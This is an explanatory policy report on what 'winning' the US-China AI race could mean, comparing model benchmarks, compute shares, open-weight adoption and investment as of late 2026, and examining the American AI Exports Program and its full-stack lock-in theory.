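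None of the five end states for AI is like this. Being first to build AGI comes closest, since it would also be a permanent fact of history, but people would care about it mainly because of what came next.

The Moon landing also gave the United States no control over the Soviet Union, which kept its nuclear missiles and later launched a series of space stations. Officials who expect the winner in AI to set global standards and gain military benefits want much more than the Moon landing delivered. And the United States won partly because people treated a Moon landing as the goal of the race. The Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first human into orbit, so it would have won if either had been the goal.

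The atomic bomb may be a better comparison, since it did change the balance of power. Roggeveen points out that it would have mattered enormously if Nazi Germany or Japan had built the bomb first. He is less sure that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. In his view, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a greater weapon than the bomb, and on whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long contest for advantage.

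### Does a race need a finish line?

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race needs "a clearly defined goal state". Countries compete to have a larger gross domestic product (GDP), but no level of GDP ends the competition, so, as the paper puts it, "there is no GDP race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive strategic advantage would be a proper goal state for AI and doubt that anything else could be.

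Their second reason for tying the idea of a race to a decisive advantage is that losing is much less frightening if the winner has no such advantage, because the winner can't dominate the other countries, which may catch up later.

The point about goal states is weaker than it looks, because Sacks did define one: 80% of global compute in five years. That target is arbitrary, but a race can have an arbitrary finish line. The point about the consequences of losing is much stronger. If the United States had 75% of global compute in 2030 instead of 80%, it would have missed the target and very little would follow. Setting a target can make the contest a race, but it doesn't show that winning is worth any sacrifice.

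One reply is that contests over technical standards can end for good without conquest. This happens through *lock-in*, when so many people have built on one technology that switching to a better one isn't worth the expense. In the 1980s the videotape format VHS beat Sony's Betamax so thoroughly that Sony began selling VHS machines itself, even though nobody had defined in advance what would count as winning.

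The plan's claim that the largest ecosystem would set global standards seems to reflect a similar idea. Ponce de León describes how this could happen. Better models attract more users, whose data helps developers improve the models further. He suggests that the greatest advantage may come from building "dependent ecosystems" in which American AI is essential infrastructure, rather than from having the best single model. A country that missed its chance to set the standards might then find it very hard to catch up, which would answer Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about the consequences of losing.

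Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI works this way. They find few network effects in AI products, meaning that a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person when others use it too. They also note that the leading laboratories swap places in the rankings every month, but they accept that there are strong arguments on both sides.

Lock-in probably depends on the layer of the stack. A company that rents a model over the internet can often replace it quickly, while a government that has built data centers around one company's chips, and trained its engineers to use them, would pay far more to switch. So the reply is partly right, because a standards contest can have a winner. But the win would cover one layer of the stack rather than AI as a whole, and it might not last, as VHS's win didn't once DVDs replaced it.

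### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, and Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND reject the idea of a single race altogether. They count five races between the United States and China:

- to innovate, which includes the race to AGI
- to integrate AI into the military and intelligence agencies
- to integrate AI into the economy while managing the disruption
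- to shape the world's AI infrastructure and standards
- to the bottom, as both countries cut corners on safety

Three of these roughly match end states that officials have named. The race to integrate AI into the economy doesn't, and it is a serious omission from the tests Sacks and Krishnan proposed. A country could sell AI to the whole world while its own factories barely used it. Kahl and Mitre consider this a danger for the United States, because China leads in installing industrial robots and already has "dark factories" that run around the clock without human workers.

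Both countries should want to avoid the race to the bottom. Kahl and Mitre include it because moving fast in the other four races makes accidents and misuse more likely, and they recommend narrow cooperation with China on safety. Market share and test scores would not measure this kind of loss.

They thought the United States might have a narrow lead in the race for AGI but a more precarious position in the other races. Kahl took the argument further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). He thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" split, in which American companies lead in the most advanced AI services while Chinese companies spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. Each government could then correctly claim to have won by its own measure.

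Analysts had complained about the missing definition before Trump made dominance the goal. In *Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI Supremacy*, a November 2024 study for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Carchidi and Soliman warned that the "absence of an explicit conception of AI supremacy" threatened US strategy. Because policymakers couldn't agree on where the race was heading, they tended to react to each new advance.

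Carchidi and Soliman define AI supremacy as having "the greatest relative ability" to manage the whole chain from basic research to products sold at scale, military uses and international politics. This definition is broader than market share or model rankings, and it explains why a country that invents a technology may still fail to benefit from it. But it is relative and sets no threshold for winning, so a country could have supremacy by a tiny margin and lose it the following year. Applying it also requires weighing research against sales and diplomacy, and the definition doesn't include weights.

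The Action Plan didn't settle what would count as winning. When it came out, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council was still asking, "what are we racing toward?" His colleagues Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal observed that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all wanted to win the AI race but had "no common scoreboard".

### Has the United States already won?

On June 30, 2026, Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, declared the United States "the undisputed winner" in AI. Seventeen days later, after the release of Kimi K3, Sacks complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He told Axios he still believed the United States would win if it stuck with Trump's approach, which implies it hadn't won yet.

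Trump also spoke as if the race were still on. At a golf tournament in Ireland in mid-September, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the India Today report *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). The report doesn't explain what the winner wins. The Italian site Notizie.it added an answer in *Trump in Irlanda*, translating the line as "whoever wins the race to artificial intelligence will win everything".

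Wiles's claim is hard to defend under most of the end states. Sacks's deadline for market share was still four years away. Hegseth had told the military to expect a race for the foreseeable future. The United States had no decisive strategic advantage, since a Chinese company was free to release a competitive model and planned to let anyone download it. American companies may well have had the most capable models on June 30, but by July 17 a Chinese model led one of the rankings Sacks was watching.

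Her claim makes most sense if "winner" means the country that is currently ahead. That reading also reconciles it with what Trump said in September, but then winning doesn't change what the policy requires, because agencies still have to sustain dominance.

Officials can therefore justify the same policies whether they say the United States is losing the race or winning it. In July Sacks opposed approval rules for new models, arguing that the United States was in danger of losing. In September Trump accepted that some guardrails might be needed but played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead and had to stay there. If officials treat both positions as reasons to keep racing, nothing short of a decisive strategic advantage would give them a reason to stop.

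## How far ahead is the United States on each measure?

In late 2026 the United States was far ahead of China in computing power, private investment and AI revenue. Its best models led by only a few months, by most estimates. China had the best open-weight models, and developers on one large marketplace were using Chinese models more than American ones. Which country is winning therefore depends on the end state that officials choose.

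### Capability in index points

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gives models a set of tests and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. On version 5 of the index, released on October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 46, the best score for an open-weight model.

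A few days earlier, the gap was only three points. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Kimi scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the old version of the index. The models were the same, so the other nine points came from the change of tests.

Secrecy may explain some of this, because tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, and developers can't train their models on material they haven't seen. But the new version also covers different skills, with a weight of 15% on a test of scientific research tasks and 10% on a set of very hard reasoning and knowledge questions. In Moonshot's own results, reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi scored 38.1 and 39.4 on these two tests, while Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 and 60.9. On those numbers, the two tests would account for about six of the 12 points. On a coding test that stayed in the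 index, Kimi was almost level with Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

The gap grew again in November, this time because of a new model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is 19 points above Kimi's October score.

User votes show a much smaller US lead. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and the site turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the week of November 16 to 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general ranking with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd with 1,488, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%, so voters would prefer Kimi K3's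 answer about 44% of the time.

The gap was also 39 points in March 2026, when the scores were 1,503 and 1,464. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index for both scores and for a gap of "roughly 2.7%". The percentage means very little because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage without changing which model wins.

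Arena is also a weak test of difficult work. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, but Arena voters gave it the same rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the top American model in March. Most people probably don't ask questions hard enough to separate the two.

### Capability in months

Points on an index are hard to interpret, so researchers also estimate how long one group of models takes to match another. The engineer Sebastian Raschka did this for open-weight models in December 2026. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he found the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as an open-weight model, then counted the days from the closed model's release to the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which stays on one scale over time and so avoids the problem of changing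 tests.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, which matched its score. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models were two to six months behind.

EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) cited a different number from the same study, reporting that Kimi had reached the American level "within 93 days". But 93 days was the age of Fable 5.1 on December 3, when Raschka compared the current leaders. That figure rises by one every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

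Other estimates from 2026 range from three to eight months:

- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. The gap on its own index was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
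- In July Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five (Interconnects' *Kimi K3*).
- Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

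These numbers don't all measure the same thing. CAISI compared American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI, Mozilla and Raschka compared closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons overlap because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Raschka's list also includes American models such as Llama 3.1 and Amazon Ergo.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. An official can therefore cite private tests to claim a long lead or public ones to warn that it is short. Private tests probably better predict how a model will handle unfamiliar work.

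The gap also varies by skill. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse at hacking tasks than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Axios' headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) therefore went too far. It appeared the day after Kimi K3's release, shortly before the test results. At the time, many people in Washington had been counting on a lead of six to 12 months.

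### Unreleased models and copying

All of these comparisons leave out models that outsiders can't use. CAISI's chart, for example, covers only publicly released models. Companies restrict access to some of their best systems. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox.

Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company releases an equally good one in August. Outsiders would measure a lag of three months, but the American company would have had the capability for seven. Chinese companies can hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro about 11 days before it published the parameters, so Raschka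 would have found a lag of about 53 days if he had used the earlier date.

Which gap matters depends on the end state. The public gap is the right one for market share, because foreign customers can choose only among models that are on sale. For a decisive strategic advantage, the best model inside a laboratory would matter more, but only the laboratory and perhaps its government know how good that model is.

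Chinese companies can also narrow the American lead through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities independently. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that American companies' roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would give them a lead of about 13 months without distillation, but only 6.5 months with it. The estimate comes from a model of how compute turns into capability, so it is less direct evidence than test results. China's embassy has called the accusations against Moonshot, which include distillation, entirely unfounded.

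If the estimate is roughly right, a lag in months reflects both how fast Chinese companies can copy a model and how fast they could build one alone. A Chinese company that follows three months behind might fall much further back if it lost access to American models. It also can't distill a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, so an American company could increase its real lead by keeping its best model private, even while the gap between public models shrank.

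### Computing power

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. The American share of new compute rose from 60–63% in 2022 through 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's yearly figures as reproduced in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*.

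Epoch AI gets these shares from customs records and data on domestic chip production. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI measures compute in *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on the processing power of Nvidia's H100 chip. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China.

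The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that data on Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds, because China's infrastructure is hard to observe. But the uncertainty isn't large enough to put China ahead. At the top of Epoch AI's range of estimates for smuggled chips, China would have had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, compared with a world total of 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

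Compute can also be divided by owner. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of their data centers are abroad. Neither location nor ownership shows who uses the chips, because most frontier developers rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country, and Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot did this in Thailand.

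American companies are further ahead in designing the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output comes to 23 million H100-equivalents and Huawei's to 880,000, less than 4% as much. Epoch AI reached Huawei's figure by estimating how many chips the company could supply with memory. About a third of those chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

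H100-equivalents measure a chip's theoretical computing performance. They leave out memory, software and the connections between chips, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's better software makes its real advantage larger than this measure suggests. Individual data centers show a similar difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and estimates of cooling capacity, among other evidence, to put Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

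In June 2025, Sacks said the United States would have won if American technology made up 80% of global compute in five years. China has about 10% of the compute supplied since 2022, and some of that runs on American chips. If China keeps most of the AI chips it makes and other countries design few, American companies must have designed the chips that provide around 90% or more of the total. The American share is therefore probably above 80% already, and may have been when Sacks set the threshold.

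American companies design leading AI chips, but Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of them. A war over Taiwan could cut off this supply, which the strongest part of the American position depends on.

### Downloads and use

China's strongest results are in open-weight models. By March 2026 developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, compared with 476 million times for Meta's Llama models, according to Mozilla figures reported in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). ATOM, a project that tracks open models, found that 70% of the new models developers made by modifying existing ones from late 2023 to March 2026 were based on Qwen. Llama's share fell from about 40% to 10% over the same period, according to the newsletter Technically, which cites ATOM for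 both findings.

Downloads are a rough measure of use, since some people never run the models they download and a single copy can serve a million customers. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, counts the tokens each model processes. Chinese models' share of the tokens used by businesses on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to research cited in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*.

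Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* supports a similar figure. Use of the top American and Chinese companies' models on OpenRouter was about equal in May. In June, American use grew by two-thirds and Chinese use tripled, which would give the Chinese companies 64% of the combined total.

OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch often, so it probably overstates the popularity of cheap models. It doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT directly or companies that buy from Anthropic. Token counts measure volume rather than value, and Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open models lead in tokens but not in requests. Neither downloads nor OpenRouter's totals separate foreign users from American ones, so they can't show how much of the rest of the world has adopted Chinese AI.

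By revenue, however, American companies lead. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Even on OpenRouter, closed models took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, Tom's Hardware reports. American companies sell fewer tokens there, but at much higher prices. Revenue understates the use of free Chinese models, because a hospital that runs one of Alibaba's on its own computers pays Alibaba nothing but still depends on Chinese technology.

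### Investment and research

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to the Stanford figures in Heffernan's report. This 23-to-1 ratio leaves out much of the money that the Chinese state channels through government funds. Spending by the largest technology companies is a fairer comparison. Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and four Chinese companies to spend $102 billion, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1.

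China leads in research output, with more AI papers, more citations and about 74% of granted AI patents. These totals are weak evidence of who makes the most important discoveries, and patent counts partly reflect how strongly a country encourages its companies to file. None of the five end states that officials have described includes papers or patents, and investment matters only as a means of reaching them. A large lead in investment also does not guarantee a large lead in models. The United States invests about seven times as much as China, but its models are only a few months better.

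### November 2026 under each definition

The table shows where the United States stood in November under each definition of winning that has usable figures. "Win" means the United States met the definition, and "lead" means it was ahead but hadn't met it. "Contest" means American and Chinese models were regularly beating each other. Where there is no November figure, the table uses the most recent earlier one.

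| Definition of winning | Evidence | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies design the chips behind 80% of the world's AI compute | About 90% or more, inferred from China's total share of 10% | Win | Epoch AI |
| 80% of AI compute is in the United States | 72% of the compute supplied since 2022; 78% of new compute in early 2026 | Lead | Banyan Hill |
| American companies earn 80% of AI revenue | About 91% of the combined revenue of eight leading US and Chinese companies | Win | Epoch AI |
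| American models process 80% of tokens | At most 37% of business tokens on OpenRouter in early July | Behind | @IT |
| The most capable model is American | Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points; Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 in October | Win | PYMNTS, Artificial Analysis |
| The leading open-weight model is American | Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first | Behind | HeadTopics |
| American models are "unchallenged" | The best Chinese model would win about 44% of votes against the top American one | Contest | IT之家 |

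The first four rows are versions of Sacks's 80% test. The United States passes it easily on chip design and revenue, falls slightly short on location, and fails badly on tokens.

The model rankings could change within weeks, but the compute results are more stable because companies need years to build chip factories and data centers.

The table leaves out a military edge because no public figures compare how much the American and Chinese armed forces gain from AI. The tests of Kimi K3's hacking skills are the closest substitute, but they measured a commercial model that anyone can download, and China's military may have other tools. A decisive strategic advantage has no agreed measure. The 7-to-1 lead in compute is the best argument that the United States could one day gain such an advantage, but the short lag between American and Chinese models is the best evidence that it hadn't by November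 2026.

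## How is exporting the full American AI stack meant to bring dominance?

The US government wants foreign ministries, banks and hospitals to build on American AI so early and so deeply that moving to Chinese technology later would not be worth it. Its main tool is the American AI Exports Program, which officials renamed the American SI Exports Program in 2026. The government uses the program to promote packages of American technology to foreign buyers and to help sellers with licenses and financing. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups of companies to promote, which gave them government support but no sales contracts.

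### The lock-in theory

Trump created the program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, which doesn't explain how worldwide adoption of American AI would lead to dominance. Officials and their supporters have supplied the explanation in pieces. Put together, their argument has five steps:

1. American companies reach foreign customers before Chinese companies do.
2. Customers train staff and build systems around American products, which makes switching expensive.
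3. Developers write software for the platform with the most users, and its way of doing things becomes the standard.
4. Foreign sales pay for research that keeps American products ahead.
5. The US government gains leverage over countries that rely on American technology.

The United States is hurrying because it is ahead now and may not be later. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in a public comment that the program would let Washington "capitalize on its current lead" and so limit China's share of the world market (FDD, 2025).

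Huawei's telecom business is the closest precedent. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) also compares AI exports with the contest over 5G networks. Huawei had sold many phone companies their 4G equipment at low prices, often with loans from Chinese state banks. The first 5G networks ran on top of 4G ones, and equipment from different makers did not always work well together, so Huawei's 4G customers had a strong reason to buy from it again.

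Replacing Huawei's equipment was possible but expensive. In 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The US Congress has made about $5 billion available to help small American carriers replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. This precedent supports the claim about switching costs, but those costs did not stop governments from acting once they decided that depending on a foreign supplier was dangerous.

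American cloud services provide similar evidence. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. But Winter-Levy and Tawil also note that France is moving its Health Data Hub, a national collection of medical data for research, off Microsoft's Azure cloud. French officials first promised the move in 2020, so it has taken years.

For developers and standards, the best precedent is CUDA, software that Nvidia released in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for other kinds of calculation. Researchers wrote AI tools for CUDA, which made Nvidia's chips more useful and led more programmers to learn CUDA. Rival chipmakers have struggled to attract programmers ever since. *Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearMarkets, argues for repeating this across the whole industry, so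 that chips, cloud platforms, software frameworks and development standards all continue to run on American technology.

The same process can work for China, however, because Alibaba's Qwen is already the most common starting point for developers who modify existing models.

The link between foreign sales and research has weaker support. RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025) argues that chip companies that lose markets soon have less to spend on research. It cites Nvidia's estimate that US export controls initially cost the company about $400 million in revenue. But Nvidia's research spending kept rising after the controls began in 2022, because demand elsewhere was growing fast. Foreign revenue would matter more to research if US investment in AI slowed.

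Supporters openly describe AI exports as a source of leverage. The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argues in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that the government can now use America's "market dominance" to have its economic and security interests accommodated.

The United States has used this kind of leverage before. In 2019 it restricted exports to Huawei, then the world's second-largest smartphone maker. The company's new phones lost access to Google's apps and services, and its sales outside China collapsed. Huawei responded by building its own operating system, so the same threat would be much weaker today. The restrictions were also meant to punish a rival company. Nobody knows whether the United States could change a friendly government's policy by threatening to cut off its AI services, and a government that expected such a threat could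 buy elsewhere.

### What Executive Order 14320 requires

The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set up the program and told him to invite proposals from consortia, or groups of companies. Each proposal must include a *full-stack export package*, an offer to supply all five layers of the AI stack to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, gives the detailed rules in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026).

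The table compares these rules with a package that Commerce later chose. The description of the package comes from Salesforce, its lead company. A "country of concern" is a legal category that includes China.

| Layer | What it covers | Main rule for suppliers | Salesforce's package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51% of the value should come from US manufacturing | Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud system, running on US cloud infrastructure |
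| Data | Data pipelines and labeling | No companies from countries of concern | Data 360 and Informatica, which connect and manage data |
| Models | AI models and systems | The owner must be at least 51% American, with an exception for some open-weight models | Salesforce's own xGen models and other companies' models |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | No companies from countries of concern | Einstein Trust Layer and Salesforce Shield |
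| Applications | Software for particular tasks or sectors, such as health care or farming | No companies from countries of concern | Agentforce, a set of ready-made AI agents for customer service and case management |

The 51% rule for hardware counts American assembly and related services as well as parts, and Commerce can still choose a package that falls below 51%. Without that flexibility, many applicants might have struggled, because AI hardware depends so heavily on Taiwan's TSMC.

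Commerce is much stricter about China. It bars Chinese companies as members, subcontractors or local partners. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the exclusion of Chinese technology as "near total". Applicants can't use open-weight models from Chinese developers either, which rules out Kimi and Qwen. An open-weight model from a French company could qualify if an American company installed, adapted and supported it.

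Trump named no target countries in the order, so applicants choose at least one country or regional bloc and describe the foreign competition there. They must also explain who would build, own and operate the system, but they don't need to have found a buyer.

The commerce secretary selects the packages after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the White House science director, Kratsios. They judge whether each package is in the "national interest", without a scoring formula or a limit on how many they can choose.

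The White House order also directs agencies to use their existing financial tools to support the chosen packages, within the law and the money Congress provides. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates this help. Three agencies supply most of it:

- The Export-Import Bank can lend money directly, or guarantee a private loan, which means repaying the lender if the borrower doesn't.
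- The US International Development Finance Corporation can buy a share of a project (equity), finance it alongside private investors, guarantee credit, or insure investors against political risks such as war or a government seizing their property.
- The US Trade and Development Agency can pay for technical help and for studies of whether a project would work.

### From application to foreign buyer

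Each consortium was led by an "anchor member", which had to be an American company with experience of selling abroad. The biggest supplier in every layer also had to be a member of the group. The anchor member filed the proposal through a government website, listing the suppliers for each layer, the countries the group wanted to sell to and the federal help it sought. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, led one of the successful applications.

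Proposals went first to the National AI Center, now the National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the "primary national gateway" for exporting American SI. Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide on it within another 60 days. A complete proposal filed on the June 30 deadline would therefore have had an answer by about September 20. Commerce announced its first choices on November 16, about eight weeks after that date.

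Salesforce's package is now on a government "menu" of packages that US commercial diplomats will offer to foreign governments and other customers, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

Suppose a health ministry wants AI agents that can answer patients' questions. A US commercial officer could introduce the ministry to Salesforce, and it could choose the whole package or only the parts it needs. The ministry and the company would negotiate a contract as they would without the program. If the deal involved chips that need an export license, Commerce could review the application ahead of others. If the ministry needed a loan, officials could refer it to the Export-Import Bank, which would apply its normal lending rules. The ministry could choose a different supplier until it signed the contract.

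Selection for the menu does not guarantee a license, a loan or a buyer. The Free Press Journal likewise describes selection as providing access to government support, not an export contract.

Faster license reviews may be the most valuable part of that support. Mondaq cites reports of large backlogs and staff departures at Commerce. On the day it announced the 33 groups, the department also issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which increased the demand for licenses by covering advanced chips going to five more countries.

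### Results by late November 2026

The first deal that officials linked to the program came before applications opened. On March 16, 2026, the Korean retail group Shinsegae and Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, signed a memorandum of understanding in San Francisco. According to The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026), the companies planned a 250-megawatt data center, which would be Korea's largest for AI, and agreed to set up a joint venture by the end of the year.

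Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the ceremony. He called the partnership a "historic milestone" for Korea and promised to support it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Strategic Partnership with U.S. Reflection AI*. But a memorandum of understanding usually records companies' intentions without binding them. Commerce hadn't selected any packages yet, so this deal can't show whether being selected helps a company find customers.

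Companies submitted 78 applications during the April 1 to June 30 window, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Nineteen anchor companies lead the 33 consortia that Commerce designated on November 16, with several leading more than one. The Free Press Journal lists Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the leaders.

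Commerce approved 33 of 78 applications, or about 42%, in its first round. It presented the 33 as an initial group, so it may still approve some of the other 45. But these are counts of sellers and would be the same if no foreign customer had bought anything, so they don't yet show that more of the world is adopting American AI.

### Would companies make these deals anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in June 2026 that the program risked "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". They complained that the government had left the main strategic choices to companies while telling them little about which countries mattered most or what foreign governments wanted to buy.

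The Salesforce package illustrates the problem. Salesforce already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so if it wins a contract in another country next year, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the program helped.

Winter-Levy and Tawil want officials to ask whether a deal has a serious customer, whether the country could lean toward either the United States or China, and whether the customer would find the technology hard to remove later. Their criticism is therefore compatible with the lock-in theory, because they want the government to seek lock-in where it would not otherwise happen.

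CNAS (2025) made a similar recommendation before Commerce wrote its rules. The think tank wanted public money to go only to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. It also wanted officials to concentrate on "swing markets" where companies might invest too little.

Commerce took up part of this idea. Its call for proposals favors markets where American involvement could influence a choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But an applicant can qualify without meeting that test, and the four considerations Commerce lists for its final decision don't include whether a sale would happen without help.

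Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that a stricter test would create another problem, because deals that can't go ahead without government help are also the most likely to become "white elephants" with no sustainable business behind them. For example, a government could pay for a large data center in a country that China was courting, then find that few local companies wanted to use it.

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026), Under Secretary William Kimmitt said that continued US leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". In another department statement, he said the program would support well-paid American jobs and help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure used American technology, standards and values. CyberScoop reports that Lutnick said the aim was to get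 American AI systems "deployed at scale around the world".

Another argument for exporting the full stack is convenience. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) promised Asian and Pacific governments that the United States would package its stack "for each customer nation's convenience". A small country might not have enough engineers to choose chips, a cloud service, a model and security software separately and make them work together. Chinese competitors are also looking for customers, and Huawei has expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft*.

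Winter-Levy and Tawil agree that governments can sometimes solve problems that companies can't. A foreign bank or electricity company might want assurances about security or regulation that no supplier could put in a contract. Some governments also want to know that a large AI project fits into their wider relationship with Washington.

The criticism matters more for some kinds of support than for others. Introducing Salesforce to a ministry that would have called the company anyway wastes some officials' time. Lending public money to a project that private banks would have financed is a more serious mistake, because the government takes on risk and gets nothing extra.

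### Bundles and buyers who want to mix

The government has reason to prefer bundles because an American group that supplies all five layers leaves none for a Chinese company to supply. The customer would also have to replace more to switch suppliers, because its data, security software and applications depend on one another.

Many buyers want to combine products from different countries instead of buying the full American stack. They might choose American chips because those are the fastest, a local cloud company because the law requires data to stay in the country, and a Chinese open-weight model because it is free to download. Using several suppliers also gives them more bargaining power and makes them less dependent on any one government.

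This is a particular problem in the countries the program most needs to win over. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that governments in contested markets are the most eager to hedge between Washington and Beijing. The NYU Development Research Institute's *America's AI Export Strategy* supports the program but warns that the United States will lose deals "by default" if it doesn't treat its partners' concerns as legitimate.

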